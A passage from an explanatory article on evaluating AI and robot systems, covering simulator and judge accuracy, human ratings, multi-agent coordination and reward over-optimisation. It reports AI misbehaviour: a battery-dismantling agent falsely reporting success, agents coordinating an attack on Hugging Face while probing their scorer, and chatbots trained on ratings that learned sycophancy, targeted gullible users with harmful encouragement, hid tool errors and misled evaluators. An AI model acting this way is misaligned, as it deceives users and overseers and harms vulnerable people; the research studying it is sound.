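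*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) replaced the physical robot with a video model that generates what the cameras would show after each movement. It generated 4,186 runs with eight policies, starting from the first images of RoboArena trials. GPT-4o scored each run's progress from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores correlated with the RoboArena leaderboard (r = 0.989, rank correlation = 0.970).

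The evidence is fairly strong even with only eight policies, since the approximate 95% interval for r runs from 0.94 to just under 1. But agreement improved with the number of trials, so a developer who ran only a few dozen couldn't expect the same accuracy. The video model had also learned from recordings of the type of robot RoboArena uses, and it may do worse on an unfamiliar type. RoboArena's leaderboard is also imperfect. A statistical analysis cited in the survey by Li and colleagues found, with 90% confidence, that the leaderboard's formula ranked two policies in a group of four in the wrong order.

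*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports much weaker agreement. The average correlation (r) between simulated and real scores was 0.40 for a simulator called SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. Agreement also varied widely between conditions. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real trials when instructions changed, but when the images changed, its ranking had no correlation with the real one. In that condition, it ranked GR00T N1.7 fourth, although the policy came first in the real trials.

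Random error may explain some of this disagreement. The real trials included only five runs for each policy, task and type of change, or about 45 per policy and type of change if all nine tasks counted. A success rate near 50% over 45 runs has a standard error of about 7 points, which would often be enough to reverse the ranking of similar policies.

A little extra training in REALM raised the average correlation (r) from 0.79 to 0.88, perhaps because the simulator's unfamiliar appearance no longer interfered with the policies. Too much of this training could make the policies repeat fixed movements, which would hide how they respond to change.

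A developer can use simulator results without trusting them completely. SureSim, a method that Li and colleagues describe in their survey, combines many simulated runs with a small number of matched real ones to calculate a confidence interval for real performance. The simulated runs make this interval narrower than the real trials alone would give, but only if the matched runs agree well.

### Who marks the trial

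All of these comparisons depend on the scores being right. The programs that mark simulated runs can be wrong in the same ways as τ-bench's database check. In an example from Li and colleagues, a program counted a bottle as placed in a bin when the robot had knocked it off the table. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) found both false successes of this kind and real successes marked as failures. Correcting the programs changed the reported success rates of published policies.

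Li and colleagues report that people at the Toyota Research Institute score the robot's runs on hardware, and that a second check of about 27% of these runs found a 2.31% discrepancy in the success rate. This is small compared with the random error in most robot tests. The institute also hid from its evaluators which policy they were watching, so they couldn't favour their own policies.

Human evaluation is slow, however, and an automated system can run and score tests all night. AutoEval, which uses a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) as the judge, completed about 850 trials on real robots in 24 hours with three human interventions. Its developers require the judge to be over 95% accurate before they rely on it.

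Judges are often much less accurate. On FailBench, a collection of robot attempts, the best of 13 judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures). None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where parts have to fit together, perhaps because a camera can't show whether a plug is fully in its socket. If a judge is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures, a policy that succeeds in 80% of runs will score 66%, and one that succeeds in 20% will score 34%. The better policy still ranks higher, but the gap between the two shrinks from 60 percentage points to 32.

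Real judges tend to err in the policy's favour. One marked 61 of 101 failed runs as successful. In another experiment in Li and colleagues' survey, researchers gave judges videos of a robot losing progress, with an added line of text saying the robot was making progress. Wrong verdicts were 10 to 35 percentage points more common with this line than with a neutral one. A warning that the text might be wrong removed most of the effect.

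False confirmations occur with physical work too. Li and colleagues describe an agent that controlled a machine for dismantling electric-car batteries. With one way of operating the machine, the agent failed the harder task 13 times, and in 11 of those failures it falsely reported success, listing screws as removed when they were still in place. Looking at the battery would have revealed the error, which couldn't be detected from the agent's report alone. Direct observation isn't always enough either. The section on training experiments describes a simulated grasp that fooled human raters.

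### Partial progress

If a robot opens a drawer, puts a pen inside and leaves the drawer slightly open, a success rate counts the run as a failure, the same as if the robot had never moved. Partial credit distinguishes the two, and it can also reduce the number of trials needed because each run provides more information. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a method that needed 598 runs in total to compare policies by their progress, while a fixed plan used 2,000. The method saved runs partly by stopping each comparison once the evidence was strong enough.

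Systems can rank differently on progress than on task success. On one test of household tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved more of the intermediate goals than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (67.4% against 65.3%), but Claude completed more whole tasks (64.0% against 62.3%). Both differences are small, but such a reversal could happen if one model often gets most of the way through a task and the other more often either finishes or fails early. Completed tasks are what matter to a user who wants a drawer closed, though a developer looking for what to fix may learn more from the intermediate goals.

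Partial credit can also reward steps that don't lead to completing the task. In another experiment in the survey, an agent's progress score for inserting a tube rose from 4 to 36, but the agent never completed the task.

Ranawaka and colleagues used intermediate steps as starting points. They began simulated runs partway through a task, for example with the drawer already open, and compared the results with real success on the whole task. On three long tasks, this raised the average correlation (r) from 0.90 to 0.95. Policies failed less often at the first step, so they were easier to tell apart in simulation. But π0.5 completed the drawer task in 76% of these simulated runs and 60% of real ones, so the new score is useful only for ranking policies.

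Runs with the same outcome can differ in quality. In Wang and colleagues' examples, two robots succeeded, but one picked up a packet of cream cheese in one smooth movement while the other missed it and tried again. The AI judges preferred the smooth run, and they agreed with human annotators in about 92% of comparisons of simulated runs from the seven tasks. Their judgments are useful for comparing movements, but a smooth run still fails if it leaves the cheese in the wrong place.

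### How many trials, and under what conditions

Robot trials are slow, so researchers often run only 10 to 25 per task, which leaves the wide margins described in the theory section. More trials on the same day may not help if the conditions later change. In one case from Li and colleagues' survey, a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganised the laboratory, researchers repeated the test with the same starting positions, and the policy succeeded in none of eight trials. Chance can't easily explain the drop. The original 65% was a fair estimate of the policy's success rate in the old laboratory, but weak evidence of how it would perform in a customer's kitchen.

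It is therefore better to alternate between policies than to test one on Monday and the other on Friday. When the trials alternate, a change in the light or a loose gripper will affect both policies.

Researchers can safely save trials by stopping early if they use a statistical test designed for repeated checks. One method for ranking several policies needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other rigorous methods. If researchers instead check an ordinary significance test after every few runs and stop as soon as the result is significant in the new policy's favour, they will too often accept a change that makes no difference. In a simulation that Li and colleagues cite, this happened 16% of the time, about three times the intended rate.

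### What people think of the robot

None of these measures shows whether people want the robot around. Researchers usually ask them in a questionnaire after the session. In Godspeed, a common one (Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues, 2009), people rate how humanlike, lively, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems. They use five-point scales between pairs of words such as "unfriendly" and "friendly" or "incompetent" and "competent". No item covers whether the robot completed its task.

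People may even like a robot more when it makes mistakes. In *To Err Is Robot* (2017), Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues had a small humanoid robot ask people questions and give them Lego tasks, making deliberate mistakes with some of them. Those participants liked the robot significantly more than people who met the flawless version did, but the two groups didn't rate its intelligence significantly differently. The mistakes were visible and harmless, and might have been charming, so the effect probably wouldn't extend to harmful mistakes such as spilling someone's medication.

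Observing how people behave with a robot isn't a reliable substitute for asking what they think of it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room and then staged a fire alarm. All of them then followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly. If continued use were treated as a sign of satisfaction or success, this robot would have received a perfect score.

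Most studies also measure first impressions. In 2004, Kanda, Hirano and colleagues reported on two English-speaking robots that spent two weeks in a Japanese primary school. Children crowded around them in the first week, but interest fell sharply in the second. Because of this novelty effect, a questionnaire on the first day would have measured mostly excitement. Conversely, people who find a robot awkward at first may like it better once they know how to use it. Researchers can detect either change only by asking the same people again after weeks of use.

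Published ratings may also hide failures. In many experiments, a hidden person controls the robot (the Wizard of Oz method). Riek (2012) reviewed 54 such experiments and found that only 3.7% reported measuring the operator's errors. Participants are therefore rating abilities that partly belong to the operator, and readers usually can't tell how often the operator made mistakes.

Leaving out sessions in which the robot broke down has a similar effect. Suppose 50 people try a robot that is meant to fetch a drink. It crashes in ten sessions, and the researchers exclude these as technical problems. In the other 40, it brings the drink 32 times, so the study reports 80% success, along with those 40 people's average rating of 4.4 out of 5. Across all 50 sessions, the success rate is 64%. If the ten people who saw the robot crash would have rated it 2, the average rating would be 3.9.

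## Several agents at once: success that depends on the partner

When a hidden operator controls a robot, the robot's ratings partly reflect the operator. Similarly, when several agents share a task, the success rate measures the whole team.

Suppose two developers each build a travel agent that can do two jobs: search for flights, or book one from a list that a partner sends. Agent A learned to put the best flight at the top of the list, and when it does the booking, it picks the top one. Agent B learned to put the best flight at the bottom, and picks the bottom one. Some lists contain only one flight, so mixed teams occasionally succeed:

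| | A books | B books |
|---|---|---|
| **A searches** | 95% | 10% |
| **B searches** | 10% | 95% |

In self-play, where an agent works with a copy of itself, A and B each succeed in 95% of tasks. In cross-play, where an agent works with a partner it did not train with, each succeeds in 10%. Neither agent's way of ordering a list is better, and A's success rate depends on its partners. If half of them are copies of A and half are copies of B, A will succeed in 52.5% of tasks. If nine in ten are copies of B, it will succeed in 18.5%. The simulated customers in τ-bench are also partners, which is one reason why replacing them changed the agents' scores.

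### Overcooked

Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that self-play is riskier in cooperative games, and illustrates this with two small examples. In the competitive game, the AI plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the AI expects the human to choose the best option, which would earn the pair 8 points. If the human makes a mistake, they get 1, the worst possible result.

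To test the idea, they built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill a pot with onions, wait for the soup, and serve it for 20 points. They recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a model that imitated human players, then trained an agent to work with this model. A second model, trained on the other half, stood in for people in the tests. They trained other agents only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

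The agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse when paired with the stand-in. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because the stand-in was a weaker cook. But an agent trained directly with the stand-in did much better with it, so poor coordination must explain much of the rest. The agent trained on the first human model came closer to that agent's score.

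Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with human data scored significantly higher overall than both alternatives. It scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they kept walking in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way.

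The differences were smaller with real people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the stand-in couldn't do. If so, a team's score depends on how long the partners have worked together as well as on who they are.

It is less certain that the human data itself made the difference. The human model behaved more randomly than a trained agent, so training with it may have prepared the agent for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if agents trained in many different kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied kitchens with varied partners. It reports higher scores than earlier methods when the partner is an unfamiliar agent or a model of a human player, and claims an advantage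 with real people based on a test with 73 participants.

The game's score also doesn't measure what the partner wants. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions tries to cook tomato soup, which takes many extra moves. An agent that has learned only the high-scoring onion recipe spoils the plan, but judged by the score alone, the person was wrong to choose tomato soup.

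### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. The maximum score is 25. Agents that practise together can give these hints private meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand.

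Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published scores for two-player games. These are four of the agents that learned by reinforcement:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar AI partners | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | No result |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | No result |
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
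| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The scores come from tests with different conditions, so small differences mean little. Still, the agents would look almost equally good from the first column alone. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) also reports that teams of different learning agents scored only slightly above zero. Even the second column seems to predict the third poorly. SAD+AUX scores within 1.4 points of Other-Play with unfamiliar AI partners, but 6.6 points below it with people.

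Siu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 29 people. Each person played three games with Other-Play, which was designed to play with unfamiliar partners, and three with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules, without knowing which was which. Scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including how much they trusted it and how well they understood it. The researchers had expected Other-Play both to score higher and to be more popular.

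Unlike the airline's customer, these players could see the result, since the game reveals each card as soon as someone plays it. So hidden failures can't be the main reason why their preferences didn't match task success. People may prefer a partner whose hints make sense to them, and they can judge that accurately. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, a later study, describes SmartBot as using common human conventions.

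If the two agents were about equally successful, a preference between them could hardly have depended on success. Players' ratings of individual games in Siu and colleagues' study are better evidence. Their ratings of how well the team had played and how well the game had gone correlated with the score at only about 0.28, or about 8% of the variance. Their ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with the score.

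The later study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), had many pairs of AI agents play Hanabi and then tested some of the agents with 241 people. Some measures taken without people, including how well an agent worked with other AI agents, predicted people's preferences better than the score a person and an agent achieved together. A developer might therefore use cross-play between agents to predict which partner people will like, but should still test the scores of human-agent teams separately.

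### Pleasant conversations and workable plans

Language-model agents can talk freely with their partners, so they should be able to sort out misunderstandings. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. Two agents discuss an everyday matter, such as splitting a bill or scheduling a meeting, and each has information the other lacks. In one scenario, Maya asks Leo for help with a client pitch, but only she knows whether she can attend.

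Every scenario comes in two versions, or worlds, that differ in one private fact. If Maya can attend, Leo should review her slides. If she can't, he should present in her place. No plan is right in both worlds, so an agent that always offers to take over will fail in one of them.

After the conversation, each agent separately records the plan it thinks they agreed on. A program checks whether the two records match and meet both sides' private conditions. Kang and colleagues call this Feasibility. An LLM judge then checks Integrity, meaning whether the conversation supports the plan. For instance, a conversation fails this check if an agent made up the authority to approve something. A conversation that passes both checks is a Verified Success.

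The judge also rated from 0 to 10 how well the tested agent had achieved its goal in the conversation. Kang and colleagues report that 114 of the 163 conversations in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored at least 8 failed verification. Across 13 models, the figure was 1,010 of 2,806. Their published success rates are enough to work out what happened in the remaining conversations:

| Conversations | Failed verification | Total | Share that failed |
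|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, goal rating of 8 or more | 114 | 163 | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, all others | 77 | 77 | 100% |
| All 13 models, goal rating of 8 or more | 1,010 | 2,806 | 36.0% |
| All 13 models, all others | 225 | 314 | 71.7% |

A low rating was a strong sign of failure, but a high one was much less informative because the judge gave one to 90% of all conversations. The failure rate among highly rated conversations ranged from 16.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 69.9% for Qwen3-8B.

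Average goal ratings also put the models in roughly the right order. Their rank correlation with Verified Success was about 0.78, close to what GAUGE's satisfaction-only judge achieved. But there were large exceptions. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54), although it succeeded in only 52.1% of tests, compared with 82.5% for Gemini.

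Some of the disagreement arises because the goal rating concerns one participant, while verification also requires a plan that suits the other participant and a conversation without uncorrected errors. A buyer who persuades a seller to agree to an impossible quantity could deserve a high goal rating and still fail verification.

#### How far the verification depends on a judge

The program can't check whether a conversation supports a plan, so Verified Success partly relies on an LLM judge, Qwen3.8-Max, which was also one of the 13 models tested. The published rates imply that in 336 of the 1,235 failures (27%), the plan was feasible and only the judge rejected it. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 37%.

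A second judge, Kimi K3, agreed with Qwen3.8-Max on 90% of 240 decisions (a kappa of 0.78). In all 24 disagreements, Kimi K3 passed a conversation that Qwen3.8-Max had failed, so the models' success rates would probably have been higher with Kimi K3 as the judge. Two people who reviewed 48 conversations agreed with the program in every case and with 82% of Qwen3.8-Max's Integrity decisions.

The judge sometimes marks a conversation as a failure even though the agents completed the task. In one conversation, two people needed the same table at different times. Qwen3-8B wrongly said that the times overlapped, and its partner accepted this, but both then recorded a plan that worked. Someone who only wants to use the table would probably count this as a success, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next booking might not.

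#### One partner for every model

All 13 models talked to the same partner, Qwen3-8B. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but the results only show how well each model works with Qwen3-8B. Because the two records have to match, a model that understood everything can still fail if its partner writes down the wrong plan. Kang and colleagues didn't pair the 13 models with one another, so the study can't show whether the best partner for Qwen3-8B is also the best partner for GPT-6 Astra.

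### Tracing a result to an agent

Suppose agent A searches for flights, agent B books the wrong one, and the airline wants to know which agent to fix. It could replace one of them with a copy of the other and run the task again. If the task succeeds whichever agent is replaced, the fault lies in the combination of A and B.

Credit assignment is the problem of dividing responsibility for a result among agents or steps. Successes are also hard to divide. If a trip needs both a searching agent and a booking agent, removing either one turns success into failure, so each seems to deserve all the credit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting by averaging what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. Here, each agent gets half the credit. But the method requires a result for every subset of the team, and a team of ten agents has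 1,024 subsets.

Kang and colleagues faced a similar problem with the turns of a conversation when they trained Qwen3-8B to reach better plans. The reward arrives only at the end, so it doesn't show which turn helped. After each turn, they therefore asked the agent what plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and checked this plan in both worlds. The turn's value is

Φₜ = 0.25·(plan fits its own world) + 0.10·(plan fits its own world − plan from the other world fits it too)

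where each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The second term applies only once the agent could know the deciding fact. Each turn then earns Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁ on top of any reward it already had. In their example, a conversation with rewards of 0, 0 and 1 ends up with 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. The total is still 1, but the turns that led to the right plan now get some of it.

This training raised Verified Success from 20.4% to 28.3%, compared with 26.3% for the best standard method tested. The difference between the two methods is five of 240 tests, and each method was trained only once, so it could easily be chance. The trained model also averaged 28.3% when it talked to a copy of itself, so the improvement didn't depend on keeping the original partner.

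#### The MAST failure taxonomy

Developers can also read the record of a failed run and look for the point where it went wrong. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, created a standard list of faults for this purpose, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They studied 150 runs closely and identified 14 types of failure in three groups:

- **System design:** for example, an agent loses the conversation history.
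- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, one agent ignores what another has told it.
- **Task verification:** for example, no agent checks the result properly.

They also published more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven popular systems. Expert annotators who applied the list agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, but they had also helped to refine the categories, so people new to the list might agree less. The agreement shows that people can recognise the same faults in a record, but not that those faults affected the result.

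A single label often can't show which agent was responsible for a failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. The paper classifies this as a verification fault, which points to the later agents, although better evidence from the earlier ones might also have prevented it. In another case, the agents settled on a midpoint between their views, which didn't fit any MAST category cleanly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because failures can have several interacting causes. But it examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether faults such as ignoring another agent's message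 are just as common in successful runs, which would make them poor explanations for failure.

MAST also comes from systems whose agents share a workspace and a central coordinator. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some of MAST's failure categories, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise when separate agents each keep their own records. Such agents can fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover, such as when one never discovers that another could have done the job.

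Agents can also form a group that nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scoring program worked.

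## Training experiments: what happens when the score becomes the target

Training makes whatever behavior earned a high score more common, so a system can learn to exploit its score without ever looking for the scoring program. One of the first examples with human raters comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict these choices and trained the robot to raise the model's score. One robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball instead hovered between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

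Developers now train chatbots in much the same way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The experiments below trained or selected a system on one score and checked it with another.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs

The failing booking tool was one of four settings that Williams and colleagues tested. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, simulated users rated their conversations with the model from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which makes thumbs-up answers more likely and thumbs-down answers less likely. They repeated this with the new model until the ratings stopped rising.

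| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user is tempted to drink, gamble or steal, for example | Support for the urge | To encourage it and leave out the harm |
| Booking: the tool returns an error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, discourage the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it, which led to a good experience | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
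| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour rose along with the ratings in all four settings. The original model had rarely behaved this way, although it already tended to agree with users' politics. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling her pharmacy's medicine to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

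In the booking setting, the tool's error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which may have made the model more likely to talk users out of their trips. But the false confirmations didn't depend on training with this tool, since a model trained only in the advice setting also consistently gave them when tested on bookings.

#### Targeting the 2%

Most people with a gambling problem probably wouldn't give a chatbot a high rating for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and others, who preferred sound advice. A short profile included a hint about the user's group, such as a description of the user as easily convinced by the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits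 while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

Treating the groups differently earned the highest ratings because encouragement pleased one group and annoyed the other. It also makes the problem easy to miss, since someone who reads 20 random conversations has a two-thirds chance of seeing no gameable users.

The model could identify gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, it learned to tell the groups apart by their favourite colour, and did so faster than with the original profiles. When the opening messages contained no clue, it had to rely on how users replied, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. These shares would probably change if gameable users were rare, because a model that can't identify them risks bad ratings from everyone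 else if it behaves harmfully.

#### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing in data from public collections designed to make models helpful and harmless, had little effect even when that data made up 75% of the training data.

The second approach was to have GPT-4o mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a list of written principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking. GPT-4o mini could see the tool's error in this setting, and its instructions explained that the user couldn't see it and that hiding errors was deceptive.

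In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations. The model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. A filter limits what the model can learn from directly, but training still favours whatever users like best among the conversations that pass.

Standard tests missed much of the harm. Two sycophancy tests checked whether the model changed its answer to a quiz question, or its opinion of a poem or an argument, when the user expressed a view. A third test measured toxic language. The trained models often did no worse than the original, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Adding safety data even improved the scores of models that were still harmful in therapy conversations. The tests contained nothing like a gullible user who wants permission to gamble, so they rarely prompted the harmful behavior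 the models had learned.

An LLM judge was more useful when given conversations like those used in training. It detected the open encouragement in the therapy and political settings, but often missed the subtler steering in the other two. Only the developer can run this kind of check, because outsiders don't know which conversations the model was trained on.

#### Is the feedback realistic?

One objection is that the researchers built the result into their simulated users. The booking tool fails every time, people who try something harmful enjoy it, and some users have instructions that lead them to reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of this are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not how common it is. They add that the 2% result requires only a small minority of users to reward such behaviour.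 Real users also can't see everything an agent does, and they often rate an answer before its consequences appear. Testing harmful advice on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

This reply is convincing for bookings, where even a careful customer would reward a false confirmation. It is less convincing for therapy, because nobody knows how many real users would reward harmful encouragement. Real users' ratings are also probably much less consistent than ratings from a model following a prompt. The experiment also used small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Companies train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did for the sycophantic GPT-4o update it later withdrew, but they combine them with many other signals.

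### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), as support for their results. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long texts by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They also trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs, rewarding it for passing each problem's two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly wrote simple tests. They trained both models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

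Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and the ten students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
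| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators did worse than chance. Their errors rose by much more than their approval, so they must also have rejected more correct answers. Training apparently made the arguments harder to judge as well as more persuasive.

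The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selective quotations, and contradicted itself less often than the original model. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of them fooled the evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program, which did not fool the evaluator, passed 58.3%.

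For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, rather than PPO itself, caused most of the problem.

#### A challenge to the result

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reward was worse than the original paper suggests. (Carroll is also one of the two lead researchers on the thumbs experiment.) The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, but training cut them to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the text, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

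Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model, giving both models the full text. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model without the full text, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the improvement.

Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators also lack information. But the paper doesn't mention it, and a developer who wanted correct answers probably wouldn't hide the text from both models. The question-answering results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, though they are still relevant to cases like the airline's, where the rater can't see the database.

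Chandna and colleagues' challenge has limits too. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so people might still approve many of the 28% of answers that were wrong, and they didn't retrain the programming model. Training cut off the problem description in about a third of programming tasks, and a tight limit on output may have encouraged dense code. The programming result is still the stronger of the two, because these faults are less serious than the missing texts and the evaluators could run the programs themselves.

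### What preference data reward

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, using a language model to label features such as truthfulness and tone. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, so training on such data can make a chatbot both more accurate and more flattering.

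According to *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), the same study found that RLHF increased two of the three kinds of sycophancy it measured: praising work the user likes and repeating a user's mistakes. In a separate experiment on the first kind, Papadatos and Freedman had the model OpenChat 3.5 write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and used the reward model UltraRM to pick the best. They measured sycophancy as how much more often praise increased when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. This difference grew with the number of comments the reward model had to choose from.

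To correct this, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity, to recognise sycophancy. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward:

corrected reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

With this method, choosing from more comments reduced sycophancy. The experiment doesn't show whether the comments were still as useful, and a poem has no correct review to check them against. The method also needs access to the reward model and examples of the unwanted behaviour, so it can't correct a fault that nobody has thought of.

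### The over-optimisation curve

The experiments so far compare a system before and after optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens in between. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

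They described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n selection, where the proxy picks the best of n answers, and for reinforcement learning (RL), the gold scores were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for RL

where α reflects the initial gain and β how quickly it reverses. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d:

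| Answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a proxy score four times as high as choosing from four, but the chosen answer is hardly better. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 100 answers.

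Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Gold scores were better when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score.

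How much optimisation a given amount of data can support was unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In theory, the largest possible gain in average quality is

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

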